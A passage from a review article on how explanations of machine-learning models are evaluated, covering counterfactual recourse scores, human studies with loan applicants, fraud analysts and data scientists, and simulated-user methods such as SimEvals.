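| Cost for the person with savings | 2.5 | 4 × 0.75 + 1.25 = 4.25 |
| Cost for the person with extra shifts | 4 × 2.5 = 10 | 0.75 + 4 × 1.25 = 5.75 |

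Sparsity favours clearing the debt, while proximity and closeness to the data favour the mixed plan. Only the cost score depends on who the applicant is, and it favours opposite choices for the two people.

Even "proximity" can mean different things. By the formula above, a pay rise of £15,000 has a distance of 1.5, which is smaller than the mixed plan's. Some researchers instead use straight-line distance, which squares each change, adds the squares and takes the square root of the total. The pay rise still has a distance of 1.5, but the mixed plan now has a smaller one, 1.46.

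### No method wins on every score

Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *Recourse Bench*, compared 27 methods on four datasets and four types of model, in about 200 combinations. For each combination they took up to 50 records with an unfavourable prediction and looked for a way to reverse it. These are the results of three methods for a neural network that predicts whether borrowers will default:

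| Method | Validity | Features changed (of 20) | Straight-line distance | Distance to real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 0.70 | 7.9 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| CoGS | 0.98 | 1.3 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| CFVAE | 1.00 | 11.9 | 2.00 | 0.04 |

Wachter and colleagues' method made the smallest changes, CoGS changed the fewest features, and CFVAE always worked and produced the most realistic applicants. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that no method is universally best.

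The distances appear to be averages over successful cases only, and Wachter and colleagues' method failed for 15 of the 50 borrowers. If those borrowers were the furthest from approval, leaving them out makes the method's advice look easier to follow than it is.

No people took part in the benchmark, so it can't show which of these trade-offs a rejected borrower would prefer.

### From advice to a new decision

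Advice can fail at any of four stages before it helps anyone. An applicant may understand that they need to clear their debt but think the advice absurd, or think it sensible but never act on it.

| Outcome | In the loan case | How recent experiments measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the advice | The applicant knows which changes would get the loan | Test questions with right answers |
| Accepting it | The applicant finds it reasonable, or prefers it to other advice | Ratings, and choices between two options |
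| Carrying it out | The applicant pays off the debt | Only by asking people whether they would |
| The decision changing | The applicant reapplies and gets the loan | Only in a simulation with imaginary applicants |

### Ranges were easier to understand than single values

VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, tested how well 252 people understood counterfactuals for rejected loan applications. Half the explanations gave a single value for each feature, such as an income of $854. The other half gave a range, such as $412 to $1,013, and guaranteed approval for any application whose features were all within their ranges. Each kind came as a table of numbers, as sentences or as marks on a number line, and each participant saw one of the six combinations.

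Participants answered 12 questions, four each on which change was most likely to get an application approved, whether the model would approve a new application, and which feature of an approved application would be riskiest to change slightly. People who saw ranges got 9.24 right on average, compared with 5.46 for people who saw single values. Presentation style made no clear difference to understanding, though people finished about two minutes sooner with number lines than with sentences.

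Some of this advantage comes from the questions, which asked whether a new application would succeed, because a person with a range can often read off the answer. But real applicants also need to know whether an application would succeed. Someone told to earn £45,000 may get an offer of £44,000 or £50,000. Many participants who saw single values assumed that applications close to the suggested one would probably succeed too, which was often false.

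A single value and a range around it can have nearly the same proximity and sparsity, so those scores would not have predicted this difference. They also don't measure whether an explanation includes instructions for reaching its goal. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (Singh, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared counterfactuals with "directive" explanations, which add specific steps for reaching the goal. In its two studies, with 165 people in all, participants judged the directive explanations the most actionable. Both kinds can lead to the same altered data x′, and then every score in the loan table would be identical.

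Some evidence favours proximity, at least for learning. VanNostrand and colleagues describe an experiment by Kuhl and colleagues in which people learned to play an abstract game. Those who received the closest counterfactuals learned faster than those who received more plausible ones, which resembled the data better. However, the players didn't have to raise a sum like £10,000 to act on a counterfactual.

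### Quality ratings barely followed the scores

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared seven scores with people's ratings. They generated 85 counterfactuals for models that predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is and whether a patient has heart disease. Each of the 167 participants saw 12 counterfactuals and answered five questions about each, including whether it was understandable, plausible and satisfying. Every counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings, which they averaged into one measure of quality.

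Three of the seven scores were proximity, sparsity and closeness to the data. The others were:

- Diversity: how independent the changed features are of one another.
- Oracle score: the probability the model gives to the new class, multiplied by the probability a second model gives to it.
- Trust score: the distance from the altered data to the nearest training examples of any other class, divided by the distance to the nearest examples of the predicted class. A high value means that the altered case sits well inside its new class.
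- Completeness: the share of the importance SHAP gives to the top five features that belongs to features the counterfactual changes.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with quality, at 0.31, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in the ratings. The other six correlations were all weaker than 0.1, including the one for completeness, which is the score most like a faithfulness score because it measures whether the counterfactual changes what the model relied on.

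The correlations also differed between datasets. In the mushroom dataset, proximity, sparsity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with several of the ratings, between −0.38 and −0.64. In the obesity dataset, the correlations were mostly positive, including those for diversity, and in the heart disease dataset, none were significant. A score that correlates with higher ratings in one setting may therefore correlate with lower ratings in another.

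The direction of these correlations is unclear. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so low numbers were good ratings. Liedeker and colleagues interpret the results as if high numbers were good, but they don't report reversing the scale. The average understandability rating of 1.87 makes more sense on the original scale, because on a reversed scale it would mean that people found most of the explanations hard to understand. If the correlations also used the original scale, people gave *worse* ratings to counterfactuals with better trust scores, though the link is weak in either case.

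The researchers then tried to predict the ratings from all 127 combinations of the seven scores, using five kinds of statistical model. On average, even the best kind did worse than predicting the average rating for every counterfactual. This is weaker evidence against the scores than it seems, because the models had only 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset to learn from. With so few, the study could also reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more within a dataset. It is good evidence that none of these scores can replace people's ratings, but it can't rule out a moderate correlation.

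Participants in the study also had no decision to reverse. Some of these counterfactuals could not have been advice, since nobody can make a mushroom edible by changing its smell.

### Willingness to act fell with distance, then levelled off

*Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024) came closer to a real loan refusal. In the study, 362 people in Japan who were interested in a car loan imagined applying for one. They submitted 16 facts about themselves, including their education, job, working hours and use of LinkedIn. Two weeks later, they all learned that the lender had turned them down, and each received five suggested changes to their profile.

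The suggestions came from a pool of 4,057 real profiles. For each participant, the researchers picked one profile that differed in as few features as possible, one at the smallest overall distance and three at random. Participants rated each suggestion from 1 to 7 on whether it was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and on whether they would carry it out to get the loan.

Distance was not significantly related to whether people found a suggestion reasonable. Some distrusted tiny changes. One, who learned that the difference was a university degree instead of a junior college degree, wrote "That's it?" Others accepted very large differences because they saw them as a fair account of their shortcomings. One person gave the top rating to an explanation whose suggestions included rising from employee to company president.

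People were most willing to act on suggestions that required the smallest changes. Their willingness fell as the changes grew, then stayed about the same. A distance score could help a lender find the few suggestions that people are most likely to try, but it would be little use for choosing between a plan with six changes and one with ten, because people were about equally reluctant to attempt either.

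The finding about reasonableness is problematic because the explanations were not faithful. The imaginary lender refused any loan worth more than a quarter of the applicant's income, and everyone had asked for a third. Tominaga and colleagues left income out of the suggestions so that people would react to other features. Working from home for an extra two hours a day would not have got anyone the loan, so the participants who doubted such advice were right. People might judge small changes differently if those changes were enough to get the loan.

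The answers about acting report only intentions. Saying yes to a questionnaire about an imaginary loan had no consequences, and the experiment ended before anyone had to change anything.

### Personal costs predicted choices better

People may disagree with a distance score because it treats changes as equally hard when they are not. Choudhury and colleagues first tested this with 20 people, who imagined being refused a loan and chose between two ways to reverse the decision. In each of 20 pairs, one option had better proximity and the other had lower cost, calculated with a single set of weights that the researchers had made up for everyone.

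Participants chose the option with the better proximity 63.81% of the time and the one with the better sparsity 69.51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Because the researchers deliberately selected pairs on which two scores disagreed, these figures don't measure how often proximity matches people's choices in general, but they do show that the made-up weights were worse than none. The weights did worse because participants ranked the features differently. In their comments, one participant put changing the loan amount at one end of their ranking, and another put it at the opposite end.

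For the main study, Choudhury and colleagues learned a separate set of weights for each of 41 people. They used a method that Rawal and Lakkaraju had proposed in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (2024) and tested only in simulation. It applies the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every feature j a number βⱼ for how readily the person would change it. If two options differ only in which feature they change, the probability that the person picks feature 1 over feature 2 is:

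e^β₁ / (e^β₁ + e^β₂)

If β is 1 for debt and 0 for income, for example, the person would choose to change their debt 73% of the time. The method infers β from a person's choices and uses −βⱼ as the weight for feature j, so a feature that someone readily changes gets a low cost.

Each person made 25 choices in a first interview, from which the researchers derived that person's weights. In a second interview, people chose one option from each of a new set of pairs, where one option had better proximity and the other had lower personal cost. They picked the option with lower personal cost 80.2% of the time. Only two of the 41 people picked the option with better proximity in most of their choices.

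This is the clearest success for any score in these recourse experiments, and the researchers tested the weights on choices they hadn't used to learn them. But the score does well because it includes information about the person that can't be calculated from the model. And it predicts what people prefer, which may not be what they manage to do.

The second interview also showed that people accept only so much change in a feature. The interviewer gradually increased the change that a favoured option required until the person gave up on it. One participant ruled out raising their credit score above 780 because it would take years of on-time payments, and another couldn't see their income rising by more than 20% without a new job. A weighted sum handles such limits badly because easy changes in other features can offset an impossible change in one.

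Choudhury and colleagues therefore proposed a model that first discards any option that exceeds one of the person's limits, then picks the remaining option with the lowest cost. It correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices (84%). Those choices came from the same interviews they had used to develop the model, so it still needs to be tested on new people.

Interviewing every rejected applicant for an hour would be expensive. *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues, 2026) assessed popular cost functions both computationally and from a human perspective, and used language models in place of people to judge which changes are harder. Methods built on the Bradley–Terry model did best, but only when language models supplied extra judgements. This approach may give a lender a better estimate of what most people find difficult, but it doesn't solve the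 problem in the 20-person pilot, where one set of weights for everyone predicted people's choices badly.

Respecting a person's limits can also leave them with no way to get the loan. Suppose the applicant can't earn more and can pay off only £5,000, which gives them 15 of the 30 points they need. They would have to wait almost four years for the rest, so if they need the loan this year, no valid advice exists. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) found in computer experiments that strict personal limits can substantially reduce the validity and realism of advice. It also found that ignoring these limits can hide differences between social groups in the cost of the advice.

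Adding up separate costs also ignores that one action can change several features. Suppose the applicant would use half of any extra income to pay off debt within a year. Each extra £1,000 of pay then adds 2 points directly and 1.5 through lower debt, so the applicant needs a rise of about £8,600 instead of £15,000. Budde and colleagues distinguish an action that a person can take from a change that follows from it. A counterfactual that lists both as separate tasks makes the plan look harder than it is.

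### The closest counterfactual could slow people down

Among these researchers, only Upadhyay and colleagues scored whether the decision changed. Participants acted as career counsellors for imaginary students whose internship applications a model had rejected. The model used star ratings of four skills. Participants chose courses to raise the ratings and get the student accepted as soon as possible. In some scenarios, the student risked losing their home if acceptance took too long.

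The counterfactual was the accepted application closest to the student's own, so no other advice could have had a better proximity score. The alternative was a list of "reason codes", which ranked the three skills that most influenced the model's decision. Lenders already give this kind of explanation. Neither explanation reflected when the university offered each course, because the model had no data on the timetable. The timetable suited the advice for some students, but others needed an extra semester to follow the counterfactual.

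Two further experiments compared reason codes with attributions, which also showed how much each skill mattered, and with a pair of counterfactuals. Each experiment analysed about 100 people. The times in the table cover only successful applications, which took either two or three semesters:

| Experiment | Explanation | Applications accepted | Semesters, suitable timetable | Semesters, unsuitable timetable |
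|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 1 | Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 2 | Attributions | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| 2 | Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| 3 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| 3 | Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

Showing people one counterfactual led to no more acceptances than showing them reason codes. When the timetable was unsuitable, only about one in ten of those who succeeded with the counterfactual did so within two semesters, compared with about half of those who succeeded with reason codes. Most people followed the counterfactual exactly, even though a faster route existed. People with reason codes knew which skills mattered and more often worked around the timetable.

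Offering people two counterfactuals instead of reason codes raised the acceptance rate by 16 percentage points. It also led to faster acceptance when only one of the two suited the timetable (2.13 semesters against 2.34), but there was no significant difference in speed when both did. When neither did, people followed one of them anyway and took nearly three semesters.

People's preferences predicted these results poorly. In the first experiment, 74% preferred the counterfactual to the reason codes, mainly because it was specific. Reason codes were also less popular in the other two experiments, including the second, where they did no worse on acceptance and slightly better on time.

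The researchers constructed the unsuitable timetables so that the counterfactual would take three semesters and only one of the seven successful combinations of courses would take two. The results show that the closest counterfactual can be the worse explanation, but not how often this happens. Every application came with an explanation, so we can't tell how many would have succeeded without one. Participants also chose courses for an imaginary student with one click and didn't have to pass them, as a real student would.

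### Advice can expire when the lender updates its model

The closest counterfactual only just gets the applicant approved. Both plans in the loan example give exactly 72 points. If the lender raises the threshold to 73 while the applicant is still paying off their debt, the applicant will be refused again even after doing everything the advice required.

A change in the weights can have the same effect. Suppose the lender retrains its model on recent loans, and £1,000 of income is now worth 1.9 points instead of 2. The applicant who cleared their debt then has 57 + 12 = 69 points. To guard against this change, they would also have needed to earn about £1,600 more. *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (2025) describes a way to find the least demanding advice that still works after any change to the model up to a chosen size.

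Ahmed and colleagues tested seven methods that aim to produce advice that still works when the model changes. They generated advice for a neural network trained on one set of German credit records, then checked it against a network trained on another set. One method, LARR, gave advice that worked for every applicant under both networks. Advice from another, APAS, worked for 92% of applicants under the first network but for only 42% under both. For the other five methods, the figure for both networks was between 34% and 76%.

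Advice that stays valid for longer usually requires people to change more. On a dataset about reoffending, two of the robust methods often changed all seven features, while others changed only one. Larger changes and changes to more features worsen a method's proximity and sparsity scores, so choosing methods by those scores favours advice that is more likely to stop working. The smallest change may suit an applicant who can act within a week, but one who needs a year would be better off with a safety margin.

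### Approval doesn't always leave the person better off

Even when the decision changes as promised, the person may be no better off. The applicant with £10,000 in savings can use the money to clear their debt and get the loan at once, because the model doesn't use savings as an input. They now have a new loan and no savings. If their car breaks down the following month, they may miss a payment that their savings would have covered.

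Some changes alter a model's prediction without altering the outcome it predicts. The loan applications in Tominaga and colleagues' study included whether the person used LinkedIn. In a real lender's data, LinkedIn users might repay more often because more of them have steady office jobs. Installing the app would then raise an applicant's score without making them more able to repay. If many applicants did this, LinkedIn use would stop predicting repayment and the lender would have to drop it from the model, so the same advice would not help the next applicant.

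A pay rise, by contrast, would improve both the applicant's score and their ability to repay. Validity doesn't distinguish between these cases, because a counterfactual only has to be true of the model. Proximity and sparsity would rank the app first because it is a single small change, and a cost score would do the same because installing it takes a minute. To find out which advice helps, researchers would have to follow applicants after approval and record whether they kept up with their payments.

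## Studies of professionals on their own tasks

Most participants in the experiments described so far were not doing their own jobs. Crowd workers judged loan applications, and people recruited online predicted how an image network would label a picture of a fox. Simplified tasks like these are a good substitute for real ones only if the same explanations work best in both.

Few papers on explainable AI test explanations with people at all, whether professionals or not. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability or interpretability. Only 253 used terms suggesting that people had helped to evaluate an explanation method, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported some form of study with people.

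The true share is probably higher, because a keyword search misses papers that use other terms. The total may also include papers that mention explainability without proposing a way to explain models. Neither the 0.7% nor the 21% that Keane and colleagues found for counterfactual methods measures how many of the people tested were professionals.

### The same explanations on a simplified and a realistic task

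Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, gave crowd workers 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI's judgement of whether each meal exceeded a certain percentage of fat. The researchers made the AI wrong a quarter of the time. Its explanations either showed four meals it had classed as similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

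In the simplified task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision. In the realistic task, 65 other people saw the AI's recommendation and explanation and judged the fat content themselves.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified task: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Simplified task: people who preferred this style | 62% | 38% |
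| Realistic task: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Realistic task: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Realistic task: people who preferred this style | 37% | 63% |

People's preferences reversed between the tasks. In the realistic task, most people preferred the list of ingredients, although it made them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study the explanation in the simplified task but can ignore it when making a real decision.

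The evidence that the simplified task mispredicted performance is weaker. Accuracy did not differ between the styles on the simplified task, or overall on the realistic one. It differed only when the AI was wrong, and each person saw three such cases per style. However, the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

People who saw explanations in the realistic task got 74% of the answers right, compared with 68% for those who saw only recommendations. But anyone who accepted every recommendation would have got 75% right. The participants were crowd workers with no professional interest in nutrition, so the task was only relatively realistic.

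### Fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts. An online retailer used a model to score each payment's risk of fraud, and analysts reviewed the payments whose scores were inconclusive. In the experiment, the three analysts judged 1,300 past payments, and the researchers knew which of these were fraudulent.

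In the first stage, the analysts saw only the details of each payment. In the second, they also saw the model's score, and in the third, they saw the six features that had affected the score most. These features were identified using LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a case through a model's decision trees and records how much each feature changed the prediction.

| Information | Correct decisions | Seconds per payment |
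|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62.0% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 |

The analysts were most accurate without any help from the model. Their accuracy fell when they saw the model's score. Adding explanations seemed to recover part of the loss, but the improvement over the score alone was not significant. Accuracy did not differ significantly between explanation methods. Analysts worked significantly faster with TreeInterpreter than with the other two methods and rated it most favourably. LIME was the least popular, perhaps because its explanations were repetitive, with one feature appearing in 90% of them.

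Jesus and colleagues selected the payments for the experiment so that half were fraudulent, but in the analysts' normal work only about 15% of the payments they review are. When the analysts saw the score, they approved more than three quarters of the payments. Approving most payments is sensible when fraud is uncommon, but in this experiment it meant missing most of the fraud.

### The same analysts under more realistic conditions

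Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, ran a new version of the experiment with the same three analysts. They kept the real fraud rate of 15% and let analysts refer doubtful payments to a senior colleague, as they would at work. They also added two kinds of placebo explanation, one listing randomly chosen features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

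Instead of relying on accuracy, they estimated how much money wrong decisions would cost the retailer. Approving a fraudulent payment of $100 counted as a loss of $300, because it can lead to penalties and attract more fraud. Rejecting a legitimate payment of $100 cost an average of $80. This combined a 50% chance of losing the sale with a 10% chance of losing $300 of future business. The share of possible revenue lost is therefore:

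(3 × value of frauds approved + 0.8 × value of legitimate payments rejected) ÷ (4 × value of all legitimate payments)

The 4 stands for the payment itself plus future business worth three times as much. Each condition in the table covers 500 payments:

| Information | Revenue lost | Seconds per payment | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% |
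| Details, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% |
| Details, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% |
| Details, score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate, though it didn't significantly reduce the revenue lost. About 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from fewer referrals, which the researchers counted as ten minutes each. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve any measure of the decisions, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts down.

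Accuracy would have been a misleading measure of the analysts' performance. Someone who approved every payment would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. But if all the payments had been the same size, they would also have lost about 13% of the revenue, more than the analysts lost in any condition. The analysts were most accurate with LIME but also lost the most revenue with it, although these differences may be due to chance.

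The analysts' confidence was also a poor guide to the quality of their decisions. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME. They were less confident with the placebos than with the real explanations, so they could tell that something was wrong with the placebos, but they made about equally good decisions with both.

Neither team calculated faithfulness scores, but the placebos allow a rough test of what such scores would have predicted. Any sensible faithfulness score should rank SHAP above a random list of features, yet the analysts made no better decisions with SHAP than with the random list. There may be no explanation of the model's score that could have helped with these payments. Analysts see only the payments the model is unsure about, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model may rely on the same signs of fraud as the analysts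 do.

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusions as drastically different from those of the first experiment. The main difference is that seeing the model's score lowered the analysts' accuracy in 2021 and raised it in 2022. The findings on explanations changed less. Amarasinghe and colleagues say the first experiment found that explanations significantly improved accuracy, but Jesus and colleagues had reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. Neither experiment shows that explanations improved the analysts' decisions.

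These results don't rule out a benefit either. The second experiment included only about 75 frauds per condition, so it could have missed a moderate change in how many the analysts caught. The analysts all went through the stages in the same order, with SHAP as the first explanation method and the placebos last, so by the end they may have learned to ignore the explanations. One analyst reported ignoring explanations that made no sense, while another double-checked them. In their real job, analysts get regular feedback on their mistakes, which might teach them when an explanation is worth reading.

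To show whether explanations help, a study needs to compare predictions accompanied by explanations with predictions alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lundberg and colleagues in which five anaesthetists tried to predict dangerously low oxygen levels during surgery. They did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with neither. Nobody saw the predictions alone, so the improvement may have come entirely from the predictions.

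### Data scientists who explained the fault away

Unlike fraud analysts, who use a model's output, data scientists have to judge the model itself. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) asked 11 data scientists at a large technology company to examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, to imitate a careless way of filling in missing values. The model therefore learned to associate being 38 with a high income.

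Some participants used SHAP charts, and the others used a generalised additive model. This kind of model adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a chart of the curves shows exactly how it works. Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, and only four of the 11 questioned the pattern at age 38. One participant noticed the pattern but accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

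The charts correctly showed that the model favoured 38-year-olds. Finding such faults is part of the participants' job, but most of them missed this one. Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. A more faithful explanation would not have helped those who missed the fault, because they needed a reason to doubt the data.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience with machine learning. About half saw scrambled charts, in which the least important features appeared as the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as ready for deployment.

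Unfaithful explanations therefore affected people's opinion of the model but not what they said they would do with it. The scrambling was unrelated to the faults in the data, so the drop in confidence didn't show that people had found those faults.

Everyone in those two studies had charts, but a later experiment included a control group without them. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave 119 machine-learning practitioners a similar dataset, including the false ages, and asked them questions about the data and the model. Those who received ready-made charts spent a fifth as long on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools, which let people change an input and see the new prediction, did not solve the problem and took more mental effort.

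Kaur and colleagues think people stop looking once they have a plausible answer. They give the example of a model that predicts a 37-year-old passenger on the *Titanic* will survive. Changing the passenger's age to 70 doesn't reverse the prediction, because the passenger was travelling first class, even though it sounds as if it would.

The control group could also produce explanations, because it had code for calculating which features mattered most and a link to a program that explains individual predictions. The experiment therefore mainly compared people who received charts with people who had to do more of the analysis themselves. The extra work may have made the control group notice more.

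### Explanations for debugging code and AI agents

Three studies from 2026 tested whether explanations written by language models help people debug software. Two dealt with faults in ordinary programs, and the third with an AI agent's failed attempts to write code. None tested explanations of what a model relies on internally, so they provide little evidence about the faithfulness scores discussed so far. They do show whether people who like an explanation also do better with it.

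In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) asked 103 crowd workers who knew Python to repair one of four short programs. Some saw Python's standard error message. Others saw a language model's rewrite of it, either as brief, practical advice or as a longer explanation of the cause. People found the practical rewrite clearer and less demanding than the standard message, but neither rewrite led to significantly more repairs.

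The published counts do not rule out a real benefit from rewriting the message. Of the 35 people who saw the standard message, 21 (60%) repaired their program, compared with 49 of the 68 (72%) who saw a rewritten one. A study of this size could easily fail to detect a difference of 12 percentage points. Moraru and colleagues also cite a large randomised study in which messages written by a GPT model reduced the number of extra attempts people needed.

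Much of the difference came from one program, where Python's message pointed to the wrong line and the rewritten messages pointed to the right one. Three of nine people repaired this program with the standard message, and 11 of 17 did with a rewritten one. For the other three programs, the success rates were closer, at 69% with the standard message and 75% with a rewritten one. The samples are small, but the results suggest that correcting a misleading message may help more than making an accurate one easier to read.

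In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) studied their tool for explaining warnings about security flaws. A conventional program uses fixed rules to find suspicious code, and a language model explains each warning. In the old version of the tool, the language model saw only the warning and a short extract of the code. In the new version, it must first look up the rule that triggered the warning and read the relevant parts of the project.

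The 24 participants, ten of whom were software developers, used both versions on different warnings. They decided whether each warning was a real flaw or a false alarm and suggested a repair.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Usability rating (out of 100) | 77.3 | 85.0 |
| Correct verdicts on warnings | 46% | 53% |
| Correct repairs suggested for real flaws | 19% | 41% |

Only the difference in usability was statistically significant. The share of correct repairs more than doubled, but if the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time. The verdicts are also inconclusive, because participants had time for only about half of the warnings. No participants worked without explanations, and the new version also had a different layout, so we can't tell whether any improvement came from reading more of the code.

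Participants trusted the new version's assessments no more than the old one's. In interviews, some said that links to the code made a warning easier to understand but no more believable, and 20 of the 24 wanted developers to keep the final say.

The weakest of the three studies found the largest gains. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) asked ten software developers and ten people in non-technical jobs why an AI agent had failed at programming tasks. Each participant examined three failures, one with only the agent's log, one with an added explanation from a general-purpose chatbot, and one with a structured report containing a diagram of the agent's steps, a diagnosis and suggested fixes.

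Developers identified the cause 42% of the time from the log, 68% with the chatbot's explanation and 89% with the structured report. They took 8.4 minutes with the log and 3.0 minutes with the report. These explanations describe what the agent did, as recorded in its log, not the internal workings of the language model that controlled it.

The paper has errors that make its figures hard to rely on. In one place it lists one planning failure among the agent's 32 failures, and in another it attributes 43.8% of them to planning. The structured report also states the cause directly, so participants could give the right answer by repeating it. The program that classified the failures misclassified six of the 32, and the results don't show whether developers noticed when a report was wrong.

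## Evidence from simulated users and language-model readers

Experiments with professionals are slow and expensive, so they can compare only a few explanation methods. Faithfulness scores are easy to compute but don't account for the task a person would use the explanation for. As a compromise, some researchers have had a computer program do that task in the person's place and scored its performance.

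### Training a program to do the user's task

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, call their version SimEvals. In one of their tasks, a model sets the price of furniture, and the user has to say whether the price would go up if an item were longer. The simulation has four steps:

1. Choose the use and work out the right answers. Here the researchers can enter a longer item into the pricing model and see whether the price rises.
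2. Collect what a user would see, which is each item's height, length and price, with or without an explanation.
3. Train a separate program to give the right answer from that information, once for each explanation method and once without explanations.
4. Measure each program's accuracy on new items. If it is higher with an explanation, the explanation contains information that helps with the task.

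Chen, Johnson and colleagues compared the programs with people on three tasks. The first was predicting a model's output, and the human results for it came from Hase and Bansal's 2020 experiment. The second was the furniture task. The third was deciding whether a model's training data contained false ages like those in Kaur and colleagues' study of data scientists. For the last two tasks, the researchers recruited 20 crowd workers for each explanation. The workers practised on 15 examples with feedback and then did 15 more without it.

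| Task | Explanation | Program's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| Predict the output | Anchors (if-then rules) | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| Predict the output | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Furniture prices | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Furniture prices | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Furniture prices | Additive model | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| Furniture prices | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
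| False ages | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| False ages | Additive model | 100% | 64.4% |
| False ages | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| False ages | None (predictions only) | 67.3% | 40.7% |

On every task, people did best with an explanation that had also made the program most accurate. LIME was the best explanation for furniture prices but helped little with false ages, and the reverse was true of SHAP. As in the loan example, SHAP values compare a case with the average and don't show what a change would do. LIME estimates how the output changes near the current values, which is closer to what the furniture task requires.

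The researchers also used the simulation to design the experiment. When the program was given SHAP values for only one person in the data, it detected the false ages 63% of the time, so they gave the crowd workers charts covering 1,000 people.

Small differences between programs were a less reliable guide to how people would perform. On furniture prices, the program did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, but people did slightly worse. In a pilot study, some participants assumed that a positive importance for length meant a longer item would cost more. A program that learns what the numbers mean from labelled examples is less likely to make this mistake. People in the pilots also struggled when items had three or more features, so the final study used only two.

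A SimEval doesn't test whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation marks when its answer is wrong, would get a perfect score on a SimEval for spotting wrong answers. Chen, Johnson and colleagues therefore advise researchers to check faithfulness separately. Their results show that the information in an explanation can predict its usefulness for a task, but not that faithfulness scores can.

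### Simulating the fraud analysts

In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment with three fraud analysts. For each kind of explanation, they trained a program on 1,000 of the payments and tested it on another 500. The program lost 7.1% of possible revenue with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with SHAP, 10.3% with LIME and 9.7% with the fraud model's score alone. Neither these differences nor the differences between the analysts' results were significant.

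Martin and colleagues count this as agreement, but two inconclusive results can easily agree. The program's true loss with the score alone could plausibly have been from 4.7% to 12.7%, so the simulation would probably have missed a moderate benefit. The estimates also conflict, since the program lost least with TreeInterpreter and the analysts lost least with the score alone.

The program was no better than the fraud model at predicting the analysts' decisions. Given one payment that an analyst judged fraudulent and one that the analyst judged legitimate, the program rated the first more likely to be fraud 68% to 73% of the time, depending on the explanation. The fraud model did so 70% to 73% of the time. The simulation may have matched the analysts' overall results without resembling how they made decisions.

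### Using explanations to teach a second model

In *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" model. The benefit of an explanation is:

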